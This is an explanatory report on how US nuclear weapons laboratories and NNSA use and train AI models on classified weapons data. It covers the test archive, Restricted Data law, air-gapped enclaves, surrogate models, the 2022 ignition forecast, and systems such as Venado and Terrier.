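# Training AI on Classified Nuclear Weapons Data Inside Government Networks

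## Nuclear weapons data, the law that binds it, and the networks that hold it

The United States designs its nuclear weapons at three laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, which hold a classified archive of tests, experiments, simulations and designs going back to 1945. Since 2025 the laboratories have begun to run large AI models on closed government networks and to train models on parts of the archive. Brandon Williams, who heads the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that runs the nuclear weapons complex, treats the archive as an asset to exploit. In War on the Rocks' *This Is Not Your Father’s Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle* he describes the Genesis Mission, a White House initiative to use the government's "unique classified datasets" for better warhead designs, new materials and faster production. Others want to lock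 the same data away, because if a dangerous capability needs records that only a few governments hold, those governments can withhold them. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* warns that the laboratories' ties with AI companies broaden the attack surface, because sensitive data moves among more organisations with uneven security practices.

NNSA wants AI models to learn weapons physics inside government networks. According to the Department of Energy's *AI* page, the agency also leads the government's testing of frontier AI models outside those networks for nuclear and radiological risk.

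### What is in the archive

The oldest records come from nuclear explosive tests. The United States counts 1,054 such tests between 1945 and 1992, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025). Of these, 928 took place at what is now the Nevada National Security Site, including 100 in the atmosphere. The surviving records of a test are, broadly, the instrument readings, the debris analysis and the file on the device. This is a small dataset for machine learning, and designs, instruments and purposes all changed over those 47 years. It is also the only US record of complete weapons exploding, and adding to it would require another nuclear explosion.

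Experiments that produce no nuclear yield supply a second body of data, which is still growing. *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026), a report by GAO, the congressional audit office, describes three kinds. Hydrodynamic experiments subject a plutonium substitute that cannot sustain a chain reaction to so much pressure and shock that it starts to behave like a liquid. Subcritical experiments compress plutonium itself with high explosives, without reaching a self-sustaining chain reaction. High-energy-density experiments recreate in a laboratory the extreme temperatures and pressures of a working weapon. The Congressional Research Service counts 34 U.S. subcritical experiments since 1992, and NNSA officials said in 2023 that they wanted to reach three a year by the end of the decade.

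The archive also includes simulation codes, the programs the laboratories use to calculate how a weapon behaves, and the output of those codes. Scientists check the codes against the old test data and newer experiments, so a mature code incorporates much of what scientists learned from the tests. The output is the only part of the archive that a laboratory can enlarge at will, given computer time. It is therefore well suited to training a surrogate model, a fast learned approximation of a slow physics simulation. The Department of Energy says surrogates have dramatically sped up its weapons simulations. But a surrogate trained on a code's output learns the code's mistakes along with its physics, and the test record is the only direct check for the conditions of a full nuclear explosion.

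The rest is design and production paperwork: drawings, specifications, records of how workers made a material or part, and inspection results from ageing weapons. Much of it is text and images, which are closer to a language model's usual training data. The Department of Energy also wants "digital twins" of existing weapons, computer replicas that help predict ageing and faults. These replicas must draw on such files as well as on the physics.

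### Testing since 1992

The last US test was an underground detonation in Nevada in September 1992. The Nightly's *Donald Trump orders Pentagon to restart nuclear weapons testing* gives its code name as Divider, and SBS's *'You'll find out soon'* gives its yield as 20 kilotons. That year Congress passed, and President George H. W. Bush signed, a moratorium on underground testing. The law barred tests after 30 September 1996 unless a foreign state tested after that date. India, Pakistan and North Korea have all done so, so presidential policy now restrains the United States more than that statute does. Treaties add only partial limits. The United States is bound by a 1963 ban on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and by a 1974 limit of 150 kilotons on underground tests. It signed the 1996 treaty that would ban all nuclear explosions, but the Senate rejected ratification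 in 1999.

Since 1993 the laboratories have instead practised stockpile stewardship, keeping weapons reliable through experiment and simulation, without nuclear explosive tests. Each year the three laboratory directors report to the President and Congress on the state of the weapons, drawing partly on the archive.

It is unclear in late 2026 whether the moratorium will last. On 30 October 2025 President Trump told reporters that the United States would resume testing. Three days later Energy Secretary Chris Wright said that the tests under discussion were "system tests" without a nuclear explosion, as the Arms Control Association reported in *Trump Says U.S. Will Resume Nuclear Testing* (2025). But a White House official said that nothing had "been eliminated from consideration", according to a news report that the University of Arizona republished. In February 2026 the State Department's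 Christopher Yeaw indicated that the United States was ready for low-yield tests to match those it accuses China and Russia of conducting in secret, according to an AFP report in The Express Tribune, *US will match Chinese low-yield N-tests* (2026). Both countries deny the accusation, and some experts have challenged it. In March Thomas DiNanno, also of the State Department, told senators that officials had made no decision "on how or what any testing program would look like", Newsmax reported in *State Dept* (2026). By August Yeaw was defending preparations for explosive tests on an "equal basis", according to Defense Daily's *Yeaw Ties Nuclear Testing Concerns To Arms Control, Modernization*.

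A large underground blast in Nevada on 30 September 2026 used chemical explosives and did not resume nuclear testing. NNSA (2026) presented it as a way to get better at detecting other countries' low-yield nuclear tests. The Turkish newspaper Türkiye Gazetesi reported in *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar* that Washington had still not said clearly whether explosive nuclear tests would resume.

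Even a firm order to conduct a nuclear explosive test would take months or years to carry out. The official goal is to be ready within 24 to 36 months of a presidential decision, though Exchange Monitor, a trade publication, gives six to ten months for a simple test. For now, anyone who trains a model on explosive test data is limited to data from past tests.

### Restricted Data

Most US government secrets are protected under an executive order. An official decides that information needs protection and marks the document, and the protection may end automatically on a set date or after a set event. Nuclear weapons information is protected by a statute, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which makes it secret from the moment it is created until an official decides to declassify it.

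Restricted Data is a category defined by statute. Under the current regulation, published in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal rules), it covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy. Data leaves the category only when the government declassifies it or formally moves it to another category. The regulation forbids automatic declassification, so a test report from the 1950s stays secret until a reviewer releases it. The Department of Energy has authority over the category across the whole government, as it explained when it revised the regulation in 2018. Changing the definition of Restricted Data requires an act of Congress, unlike changing an executive order, which a president can do alone.

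Formerly Restricted Data is still classified, despite its name. It mainly concerns the military use of weapons, and the Departments of Energy and Defense have jointly moved it out of the stricter Restricted Data category so that the armed forces can handle it more like ordinary classified information. Transclassified Foreign Nuclear Information covers other countries' nuclear programmes and exists to make intelligence work easier.

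Classified information has a category, which records why it is secret, and a level (Confidential, Secret or Top Secret), which reflects how much harm its release could do. Secret/Restricted Data, or S/RD, combines the Secret level with the Restricted Data category. Much weapons work is classified as S/RD. In mid-2026, NNSA announced a cloud environment for S/RD, which FedScoop reported was its first agency-wide one for such data.

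The statutory definition is so broad that nuclear weapons information is classified from the moment it exists, whoever produces it, a doctrine known as "born secret". Under the regulation, new information that fits the definition likewise counts as Restricted Data until the director of the Energy Department's Office of Classification decides otherwise. The director considers the consequences of unauthorised release as well as the subject, according to the copy of the rules on CustomsMobile, a website that reprints federal regulations.

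The government has been more cautious about classifying the work of people outside government than the doctrine requires. An older version of the rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Privately generated restricted data*, let the department classify such work only if the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy personally decided to in writing, with a public notice to follow. The courts have never settled how far the doctrine applies to private citizens. Because the doctrine depends on content rather than authorship, it could cover a weapon calculation that a model produces for the first time, even if the model was never given a classified document.

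The regulation also distinguishes information, which is the fact or knowledge itself, from matter, which is whatever holds it, on paper or in electronic form, "regardless of physical form or characteristics". Matter is classified if it "contains or reveals" classified information. Other rules cover classification by compilation, where individually harmless items reveal something secret when combined. This language is broad enough to cover a training dataset and a file of model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, although it was not written with neural networks in mind.

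### Clearances and need-to-know

Access to Restricted Data requires a clearance recognised by the Department of Energy, which calls it an access authorisation. The department grants two main kinds after a background investigation. A Q clearance allows access up to Top Secret Restricted Data, while an L clearance allows access to Restricted Data only up to Confidential. Under the need-to-know rule, a cleared person still sees only what the job requires, so a metallurgist with a Q clearance is not entitled to see the files of a group that works on something else. The department further divides sensitive weapon data into numbered compartments, called Sigmas, and controls access to each separately.

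These controls determine who may read which documents, but they also depend on what people do after reading them. In December 2025 Williams emailed NNSA staff about the consequences of disseminating classified or sensitive information, writing "It saddens me that this message is necessary" (Salem, *NNSA head Williams ‘saddened’ by compromise of classified info, according to memo*, 2025).

### The enclave

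An enclave is a computing network on which cleared people may process classified data. It consists of ordinary servers, storage, cabling and terminals in guarded rooms that only authorised people may enter. It has an air gap, meaning that no connection runs from its machines to the internet or any other public network. Data and software enter by a controlled transfer, and whatever leaves must go through a review.

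Williams names two very large machines of this kind that laboratory engineers used on the same design project. Venado, at Los Alamos, was built with AI in mind and hosted a commercial AI model. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore, is one of the fastest supercomputers in the world and ran simulations. Williams also gives a rare indication of how much work the air gap adds. An industry team spent most of a year at Los Alamos loading its model onto Venado and making sure it would run in a secure environment, whereas a company's ordinary customers can reach the same kind of model over the internet in seconds. According to Williams, the installed model gives its outputs only to the US government.

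The administrative half of an enclave consists of permissions and records. Federal rules on safeguarding Restricted Data, which CustomsMobile also reprints, have separate sections on processing the data on computers and networks, who may reproduce it, accounting for Secret material, destruction and inspections. Each of these duties depends on having an object that somebody can count, copy or shred. A trained model fits that description less well than a document does, although the file that holds it can be counted like any other.

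The government owns the eight sites of the weapons complex (three laboratories, four production sites and the Nevada site), and contractors run them. According to GAO, about 59,000 contractor employees do the work, and NNSA's federal employees oversee them. An AI company that brings in a model joins the government and the contractor as a third party, and CSIS is concerned about the growing number of parties.

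### Four ways a model can meet classified data

"Using AI on classified data" can mean quite different things. For secrecy, what counts most is whether the weights change.

| What happens | What the model receives | Do the weights change? | Where classified content remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | Text or figures that a user puts into the prompt | No | The session, its logs and the answers |
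| Retrieval | Passages that a search tool finds in a document store | No | The store and its index, the session, its logs and the answers |
| Fine-tuning | Classified examples, after earlier training on other data | Yes | Potentially the new weights, plus the training files and answers |
| Training from scratch | Classified data from the first step | Yes, every weight comes out of this training | Potentially all the weights, plus the training files and answers |

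A model answers questions using its fixed weights and the text it is given. Answering doesn't change the weights, so the model file is the same as before even after the session and logs are deleted. Some of the design work on Aires Tide, a flight test vehicle that NNSA built to show what AI could do, fits this pattern. Laboratory engineers entered specifications for the vehicle and its payloads, got back thousands of initial options, and narrowed them down with simulations on El Capitan. A model's reply can still be classified, either because it repeats what the user entered or because it contains something born secret.

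Retrieval automates finding the right text. A search tool looks through a store of documents and gives the best passages to the model along with the question. Because the documents remain separate from the model, software can check a user's need-to-know before passing anything on, and an administrator can keep a document out of later answers by removing it from the store. The search tool's index stores the documents' content in numerical form, so it belongs inside the enclave with them.

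Fine-tuning takes a model that has already been trained and trains it further on a smaller, specialised dataset. For each batch of examples, the training software measures the model's error and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it. The new weights are *w* − *η*∇*L*, where *w* is the old weights, *L* is the error, ∇*L* is how the error changes as each weight changes, and *η* sets the step size. After many thousands of steps, the traces of any one document are spread across many weights and mixed with those of every other document, so no one can remove just the material that a particular user isn't allowed to see. Engineers sometimes freeze the original weights and train a small add-on, called an adapter, instead. The original file is then unchanged, but the adapter contains what the model learned, so for the purposes of secrecy this still counts as a change of weights.

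A model trained from scratch starts with random weights and learns only from its training data. This method suits surrogate models, which can be fairly small and can learn from simulation output that the laboratories produce in bulk. It suits large language models much less, because they need training on a large amount of general text before specialised records are useful, and a laboratory can license a model that has already had this training.

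Under the regulation, a model trained in either of the last two ways is itself classified if its weights contain or reveal Restricted Data. A surrogate that reproduces a classified code's results for any input would seem to reveal a great deal. The case is harder for a language model that was trained on a thousand classified reports but reproduces none of them when prompted, because failing to extract the data today does not prove that the weights don't contain it.

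## The weapons laboratories' case for training on classified data

A model trained on classified reports may have to stay secret for as long as it exists, so the laboratories need a good reason to make one. NNSA officials argue that AI could shorten the years-long process of developing a warhead, and that models without access to the classified archive have too little information about weapons.

In a September 2026 article for War on the Rocks, Brandon Williams argues more broadly that the weapons complex has to respond quickly to unexpected threats, but thermonuclear warheads take years to engineer. He wants AI to speed up planned warhead upgrades and help devise "prompt, precise, and proportional weapons beyond the program of record", meaning weapons outside the approved plan. He denies that this would restart a Cold War arms race. In his view, the United States is in a "capabilities race"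 with Russia and China. He predicts that an ability to field tailored weapons quickly would discourage both countries from introducing new ones, but they could instead speed up their own programmes.

Si Hammond, who directs advanced computing in NNSA's simulation office, argues for training AI models rather than just using them. He said in Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* (2025) that the agency needs "an enduring capability to train, and consistently retrain, AI models with our classified datasets". Retraining is necessary because the laboratories keep running new experiments and simulations, and the results aren't in the training data of older models.

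Siva Rajamanickam, who leads a joint training project of the three laboratories, told Sandia Lab News that commercial language models "often fall short" on questions that matter to NNSA, because their developers never had the specialised data. The article gives no test results, so the size of the gap is hard to judge.

Retrieval could close some of the gap without changing any weights. But it works by supplying the passages themselves, and each laboratory holds data that it cannot easily share with the other two. Sandia National Laboratories (2026) gave this in slides from August 2026 as a limit on retrieval and a reason to share a trained model instead. The plan assumes that a model can pass on useful knowledge without leaking the documents.

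NNSA had this plan before the current administration took office. In *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Deterrence Strategy*, Ahrens, Debardeleben and colleagues (2023) proposed extending general language models with classified weapons data. They expected such a model to digest technical documents and help engineers find the root cause when an inspection finds a defect in a stockpiled weapon. For fiscal year 2024 they planned an assistant for weapons designers, mainly so that new staff could learn what earlier designers had tried.

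### How a surrogate model works

Training surrogate models on weapons data is an older practice than training language models on it. A physics code calculates, in small steps of time and space, how materials move, heat up and react, so an accurate run can be very slow. A surrogate skips those steps and estimates the result directly from the starting conditions.

Making one takes four steps:

1. Scientists choose the inputs they want to vary and run the code many times, with a different combination of inputs each time.
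2. They train a neural network on the results, so that it predicts the code's output from the inputs. They check it on runs that it did not see in training.
3. They correct it with measurements from real experiments, which are usually scarce.
4. They use it to examine new cases, with an estimate of how wrong each prediction could be.

The third step is needed because a surrogate can be wrong in two ways. Let *y* be what happens in reality, *c* the code's result and *s* the surrogate's result for the same inputs. The total error is then

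*y* − *s* = (*c* − *s*) + (*y* − *c*)

The first bracket is the difference between the surrogate and the code, which a laboratory can shrink by running the code more often and training on the extra results. The second bracket is the difference between the code and reality. More runs do not reduce it because each run contains the same error, and a laboratory can determine its size only by measuring *y*.

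Scientists can use experimental measurements in several ways. In transfer learning, they train the network on simulations, then continue training it on data from a few experiments. They can also treat some of the simulation's inputs as unknown and search for the values that make its output match the measurements.

*Using Sparse Gaussian Processes for Predicting Robust Inertial Confinement Fusion Implosion Yields* (2019), a study of surrogates for laser fusion, splits the error estimate into uncertainty from variation between repeated experiments and uncertainty from a lack of data. More data can reduce the second part, but the first remains even with a perfect surrogate.

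### The 2022 ignition prediction

The best public example comes from the National Ignition Facility at Lawrence Livermore, which studies fusion for both energy research and stockpile stewardship. Its 192 lasers heat a small metal cylinder, which fills with X-rays. The X-rays crush a BB-sized capsule of heavy hydrogen until the hydrogen fuses. The experiment reaches ignition if the fusion releases more energy than the lasers delivered.

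In August 2021 a shot released 1.35 megajoules from about 1.9 megajoules of laser light, a gain of 0.7. The laboratory then repeated the design several times without matching that result, because tiny differences between capsules and laser pulses had large effects. Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues (2023) explain in *Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction of the First-Ever Igniting Inertial Confinement Fusion* how they used the results of those repeats to make a forecast.

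The researchers started with about 30,000 simulations of the capsule. Each simulation used different values for eight inputs, including the timing of the shock waves, the unevenness of the X-rays and the amount of capsule material that mixed into the fuel. They then trained a neural network to predict what the instruments would record, such as the number of neutrons and the temperature of the fuel.

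The team then worked backwards from the real shots. Nobody can directly see how uneven the X-rays were or how much material mixed in, so they searched for combinations of inputs that would explain the readings. The search needed about a million evaluations. A million one-hour simulations, run one after another, would take 114 years, but a neural network can do the job quickly. They then combined the results from several shots to get a statistical description of how the hidden flaws varied from shot to shot.

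The December 2022 design used more laser energy, 2.05 megajoules, and a slightly thicker capsule. The team might have only two weeks to make a prediction, too little time to run another 30,000 simulations. So they ran a few dozen at carefully chosen points and used transfer learning to adapt the old network to the new design. They then fed the flaws they had inferred from the earlier shots into the adapted network. This gave a range of possible energy yields, and the share of those yields above 2.05 megajoules was the probability of ignition.

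Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) put the probability at 50.2%, compared with 17.3% for the 2021 design. The team finished its analysis in late November and showed the results to the laboratory's leaders a few days before the shot. On 5 December the experiment released 3.15 megajoules, about 1.5 times the laser energy.

Other published figures differ. Kustowski and colleagues give 48% for the new design and 7% for the old one. *Predicting fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility with physics-informed deep learning* (Spears, Brandon and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, describes the method, and Gizmodo's *Scientists Taught AI to Predict Nuclear Fusion Success* reports its figure as 74%. About 50% is the figure to use in judging the forecast, because within days of the experiment the laboratory's director, Kim Budil, described the pre-shot odds as better than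 50%, according to FedScoop's *Machine-learning models predicted ignition in fusion breakthrough experiment*.

Either outcome of a single event is consistent with a 50% forecast, so the success proves little by itself. The predicted range of yields was a better test. Brian Spears, who led the work, recalled that the measured yield fell towards the upper end of the model's 50% probability range. His colleague Kelli Humbird told LLNL that "one good prediction doesn't validate a model". Later shots with the same laser energy also agreed with the predictions, according to the 2023 slides, though Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues wrote more cautiously in a conference abstract that these shots "begin to form a validation set".

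### Are surrogates really 10,000 times faster?

Darío Gil, the Energy Department under secretary who leads the Genesis Mission, said in March 2026 that surrogates speed up fusion simulations "by factors of 10,000 and beyond" (Nuclear News, *DOE announces Genesis Mission request for applications*, 2026). In NNSA's own strategy, Ahrens and colleagues gave a lower figure, writing that surrogates had been up to 1,000 times faster than direct simulation, with a limited loss of accuracy.

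Gil's number is plausible for a single calculation. If a code takes an hour and a network takes a tenth of a second, the network is 36,000 times faster, and the ratio would be higher still for a slower code.

It is misleading as a measure of how much faster the whole job gets, because someone has to run the slow code to produce the training data. Suppose a project needs *N* evaluations, training the surrogate takes *M* runs of the code, and the surrogate is *S* times faster than the code. Leaving out the time spent on training itself, the overall speed-up is

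*N* / (*M* + *N*/*S*)

For the ignition work, *N* was about 1,000,000 for the search and *M* was about 30,000. The overall speed-up is 33 if *S* is 10,000 and 32 if *S* is 1,000. The difference between Gil's figure and the strategy's hardly matters here because nearly all the computing time goes into the 30,000 training runs.

The overall speedup improves when scientists reuse the same surrogate, but after 30,000 training runs they would need 300 million evaluations to get even half of the 10,000-fold gain. Transfer learning helps more, because it cuts the number of new runs from tens of thousands to dozens. Fast individual calculations are also useful in themselves, because a designer can try an idea and see the result at once. Ahrens and colleagues expected this to let designers explore options that previously required too much computation.

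### Why measurements still matter

A simulation can be very detailed and still give the wrong answer. The slides by Kustowski and colleagues reproduce an earlier analysis of a 2012 fusion shot. A simulation of a perfectly symmetrical implosion gave 3.3 × 10¹⁶ neutrons, almost 80 times the 4.2 × 10¹⁴ that the real shot produced. A two-dimensional simulation that included the known flaws gave 1.1 × 10¹⁵, and a full three-dimensional simulation gave 6.0 × 10¹⁴, still about 40% too high. A surrogate trained on the first simulation could have copied it perfectly and still overestimated the number of neutrons by the same factor of almost 80.

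Comparing simulations does not reliably catch such mistakes. Different codes may use the same approximations or material data, and their developers may have adjusted them to fit the same old experiments, so the codes can all agree and still be wrong. Spears told Lawrence Livermore's magazine, S&TR, that the models contain approximations and have shortcomings (*Cognitive Simulation*, 2022). The article adds that they cannot include undiscovered physics.

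Expert forecasts of ignition have been far off. According to *Quantification of Unknown Unknowns in Astronomy and Physics* (2022), scientists originally predicted that ignition would take about 1 megajoule. It took more, and by 2022 estimates had risen to between 5 and 10 megajoules, depending on the model. A few months later the laboratory achieved it with 2.05 megajoules. The forecasts may not all have defined ignition the same way, but the models first underestimated the energy needed and then apparently overestimated it, and it took experiments to settle the question.

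For weapons, the strongest reason to train on the archive is that only the explosive test records can correct a model of a complete weapon. But there are far too few of these records to train a large model from scratch. Ahrens and colleagues wrote that a sufficiently accurate model typically needs tens of thousands to millions of training samples, and they planned to fill the gap with simulations.

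Gil has compared the Genesis Mission's ambitions to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. But AlphaFold, he said, according to Nuclear News, built on about 200,000 protein structures that scientists had collected over 50 years. Weapons scientists have no comparable collection of data on complete weapons.

The laboratories can still collect new data on parts of the problem. The Dual-Axis Radiographic Hydrodynamic Test facility at Los Alamos uses giant X-ray machines to make high-speed films of imploding mock materials, according to Scientific American's *Trump’s Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons*. Scientists can compare these films with a code's output frame by frame. The National Ignition Facility measures fusion at about 150 million degrees, but it fires only about ten full-scale shots with fusion fuel a year. A surrogate corrected with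 either kind of data may still be wrong about a whole weapon, where the stages affect each other.

NNSA wants AI to help with this shortage too. One of its projects would have AI agents schedule experiments, steer them while they run and compare the results with simulations, to get as much information as possible from each shot. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* also promises that this will reduce the number of physical tests needed. That would save money, but if the laboratories cut too many tests, they would lose the measurements that keep their models accurate.

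### The Genesis Mission and the request to industry

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. According to ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, the order calls for a single AI platform that uses federal scientific datasets to train foundation models (large models that can serve many purposes) and to develop AI agents for research. The mission aims to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade, according to AFCEA, a defence electronics association.

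A week later NNSA issued a request for information asking companies, universities and think tanks how they could help, with responses due by 23 January 2026. In its announcement, NNSA (2025) listed faster nuclear weapons development and better work against proliferation among the mission's aims, and said it wanted partners to develop "self-improving AI models for advanced physics and engineering". The questions show what the agency had in mind, though the request is not a contract or a decision to buy anything.

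HigherGov's *Transformational AI Capabilities for National Security* (2025), a summary on a website that tracks government contracts, lists NNSA's questions for companies. NNSA asked what they could do to train, fine-tune and run models in classified settings, how their systems would connect to its classified supercomputers, and how to combine general-purpose AI with specialised models based on its own data. It also wanted advice on preparing scientific data for training, building classified data repositories, governing shared data and estimating the cost.

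One question was about ways to anonymise sensitive data. Anonymising works better for medical records than for weapons data. Removing a patient's name can make a record much less sensitive, but Restricted Data is secret because of its technical content, which is what the laboratories want a model to learn.

The Department of Energy has since published 26 challenges for the Genesis Mission. Scientific American counts seven that focus on nuclear weapons and national security. A further challenge, on materials for "strategic deterrence", includes AI agents that would invent and test new ways of purifying plutonium. Three of these eight are mainly defensive: responding to nuclear emergencies, detecting proliferation and tracing the origin of nuclear material.

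Digitising the historical archive is the challenge that bears most directly on training. The Department of Energy writes that much of the archive exists only as handwritten notes, printed reports and photographs, some of which are at risk of decay. The department wants software that reads the pages, reconstructs three-dimensional shapes from drawings and links each design to its test results. Staff would start with the most valuable records and control access to the finished archive at every classification level.

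Until that work is done, a large part of the archive can't be used for training. The conversion can also introduce errors. If the software misreads a decimal point in a 1960s test report, a model may learn the wrong number, and few people are left who would notice. The department plans quality checks, but it also hopes to cut manual cataloguing work by a factor of ten.

Another challenge would link the laboratories that design weapons with the plants that make them. A design may now go back and forth between them several times because the plant cannot make a part as drawn. NNSA wants to combine surrogate models of the weapon's physics with digital twins of the production lines so that engineers can find such problems before production starts. This would require a model, or a group of models, with access to both design and production data, which need-to-know rules normally keep apart.

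### Aires Tide

NNSA's showcase is Aires Tide, a flight test vehicle that laboratory engineers designed with the help of a commercial AI model. Such vehicles contain no nuclear explosive and carry instruments that record the conditions a weapon would meet on the way to its target.

After simulations narrowed the first options, the engineers and the model refined the design over several rounds. *Siva Rajamanickam PhD*, a biography on an Oak Ridge National Laboratory conference page, refers to "closed-loop agentic systems" behind the project. In a closed loop, software feeds each simulation's results back to the AI, which uses them in its next proposal. Humans made the final choice, according to War on the Rocks.

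A plant in Albuquerque then printed the 11-foot body from a nickel alloy, nesting the sections inside each other to save time. In May 2026 scientists dropped the vehicle twice from 32,000 feet over Utah, and NNSA (2026) called both flights successful.

The project therefore showed that a commercial model could run on classified computers and contribute to hardware that flew. The claims about savings are harder to assess. NNSA says the vehicle was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster to develop than with traditional manufacturing. Williams mentions "perhaps a tenfold reduction in cost per flight test", against a usual price of $1–2 million per vehicle. These may be different comparisons, and neither separates the effect of AI from that of 3D printing. Printing the whole body at once would have saved time and material even if humans had drawn every part.

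Aires Tide also provides little evidence about the value of training on classified data. Williams describes the AI as a licensed commercial model, and NNSA's announcement does not mention training on the archive. The success might even suggest that an ordinary model with good simulations is enough for some engineering jobs. Designing a flight vehicle mostly involves aerodynamics, structure and manufacturing, which have a large public literature. Far less data has been published on nuclear explosives, and the whole device can't be tested by dropping it from an aircraft.

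### Doubts inside the weapons complex

In NNSA's own strategy, Ahrens and colleagues warn that much of industry does not check its AI systems as rigorously as the laboratories check their simulation codes. A scientist can inspect a code's equations and test each part separately, but it is often unclear why a neural network gave a particular answer. Until researchers solve this problem, the strategy would limit AI in high-consequence decisions to validated solutions or to work in which a human stays involved.

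That is a sensible rule, but it limits the gain in speed. If engineers have to confirm every important result with the slow code or an experiment, the surrogate mainly saves time in deciding what to check. The ignition team worked this way, with experts designing the shot and the model estimating its chance of success. This approach can also miss errors, because engineers will check the designs that a surrogate rates highly but may never look at a good design that it wrongly rates poorly.

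Rare cases are a harder problem. The plants often make small numbers of unusual parts, and the failure of one part can be catastrophic. If 10 parts in 10,000 have a serious defect, a system that approves every part is right 99.9% of the time but catches none of the defects. To do better, it needs examples of defects, and a well-run plant produces few of them. The archive may also contain only one relevant test, or none, of a weapon's behaviour under unusual conditions.

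The laboratories respond by building known physics into the network. For instance, a network can be penalized during training whenever its prediction violates the conservation of energy. This rules out some absurd answers and reduces the data needed, but it does not help with physics that the laboratories have left out or got wrong. For that they rely on uncertainty estimates, which should grow when a case is unlike the training data. Those estimates also need validation.

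NNSA mostly presents AI as a remedy for an ongoing loss of expertise. A designer who was 30 when the last explosive test took place in 1992 is now about 64, and an assistant trained on the archive could preserve some of what that generation wrote down. Williams lists "sparse engineering talent" among the constraints that AI can ease. Kayla Gunter, an information technology official at the agency, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *NNSA Eyes Human Machine Teaming to Boost Mission Efficiency* that jobs would shift rather than disappear and that staff would need new skills.

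But the safeguard of human review depends on the same expertise. Someone who has spent years running codes, comparing them with test data and working out why the two disagree is well placed to notice when a model is wrong. If new staff get their answers from an assistant, fewer of them will have that experience. Williams writes that AI can support but never replace human experts. That will be true only if the laboratories keep giving people the difficult work through which they develop expertise.

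## What has been built on the classified networks so far

The Genesis Mission's plans go well beyond anything shown in public by NNSA and the laboratories, which have described four systems in enough detail to examine. Venado is a supercomputer that runs a commercial language model, and Terrier is a search tool for weapons records. Chandler is a language model that the three laboratories trained together. The newest system is an Amazon Web Services (AWS) cloud environment that NNSA wants to use to connect the whole weapons complex. Only Chandler clearly involves changing a large model's weights.

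### Venado

In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, on Venado at Los Alamos. OpenAI named Microsoft as its partner and said that researchers from all three weapons laboratories would share the machine (*Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*, 2025).

According to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, an OpenAI representative came to Los Alamos in May 2025 with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of the company's o3 model. The briefcases held no weapons data, but the weights needed guarding because anyone with a copy and enough computers could run the model.

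Vox dates Venado's move to a classified network to August 2025, but Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced on 28 August that the machine had moved "earlier this year" and was now running o3. This suggests that the move came before o3 went into service. The laboratory's account is the better one to follow, but on either account, staff could use o3 for weapons work by the end of August, seven months after the agreement.

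The laboratory lists plutonium ageing and safeguards against biological threats among the subjects Venado now covers. Mike Lang, who directs its National Security AI Office, suggested to Vox that AI could help find high explosives that do not go off when dropped, and weapon parts that are cheaper and safer to make. Staff use the model from their desktop computers, much as they would a public chatbot. Gary Grider, who runs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox that he was "surprised how fast people became dependent on it". His remark is evidence of demand, but neither the laboratory nor Vox gives figures for how often the answers were right or how much time they saved.

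The weapons data that o3 handles depends on what users and connected software give it. Vox's statement that the chatbot "now has access" to some of the country's most sensitive nuclear weapons data is true only in that sense. On the same visit, Grider showed the reporter a library of magnetic tapes with data so sensitive that the laboratory keeps it off any accessible network. A model on Venado presumably cannot read those tapes unless somebody loads them.

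Vox also writes that the records of past nuclear tests are "now training data for artificial intelligence", without attributing the claim to anyone. The OpenAI and Los Alamos announcements both describe a model that runs on Venado, and neither mentions further training. Vox may be referring to surrogate models, or using "training data" loosely for anything an AI reads. Its claim is weak evidence that anyone has fine-tuned o3 on the archive.

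OpenAI probably still owns the weights, since Williams describes the model at Los Alamos as licensed, but the license terms are not public. OpenAI said in its announcement that nuclear security work would involve "careful and selective review of use cases" and safety advice from its own researchers with security clearances, so the company has some say in how the laboratories use the model. It did not say whether it could refuse a use. Ownership would be harder to settle if the laboratories fine-tuned their copy, because OpenAI would have a claim to the original weights and the government would have to keep the altered ones secret.

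It is unclear whether a newer model has replaced o3. NNSA's (2025) version of the August announcement referred only to "o-series reasoning models", which could include others. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* announced a later memorandum of understanding that covers the Genesis Mission, but in it the two sides agreed only to explore further projects and did not commit to installing a particular model. Every upgrade needs a new delivery across the air gap. If each delivery takes most of a year, as the first did, the laboratories will be using models that OpenAI's ordinary customers have already stopped using.

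Two more computers, Mission and Vision, are planned for Los Alamos, one for weapons research and the other for less sensitive science. Venado's move to the classified network cut off the unclassified research that had been running on it, and Vox cites this as a big reason for the new machines. Vox expected both in the summer of 2026, but in mid-July NNSA (2026) still described them as planned, with Hewlett Packard Enterprise building them and Nvidia supplying the chips.

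### Terrier

A chatbot is of limited use to a weapons engineer who cannot find the right report to show it. Terrier, a search and chat system for weapons data at Los Alamos, deals with that problem. Ham (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Data at Scale Using AI*, describes how it works. The laboratory already has repositories for official records and for experimental data, and Terrier gives staff one place to search. A document goes through these steps:

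1. Machine-learning software extracts the text from the file.
2. A language model writes a summary.
3. Other software links the document to related ones, with the help of specialists who know the vocabulary of the field.
4. Terrier assigns the document to need-to-know groups, which determine who may see it.
5. A user searches, narrows the results with filters and previews the files. AI generates some of the filters and specialists write the others.
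6. The user selects documents and asks questions about them. Terrier passes the relevant text to a language model, which answers with links to the documents it used.

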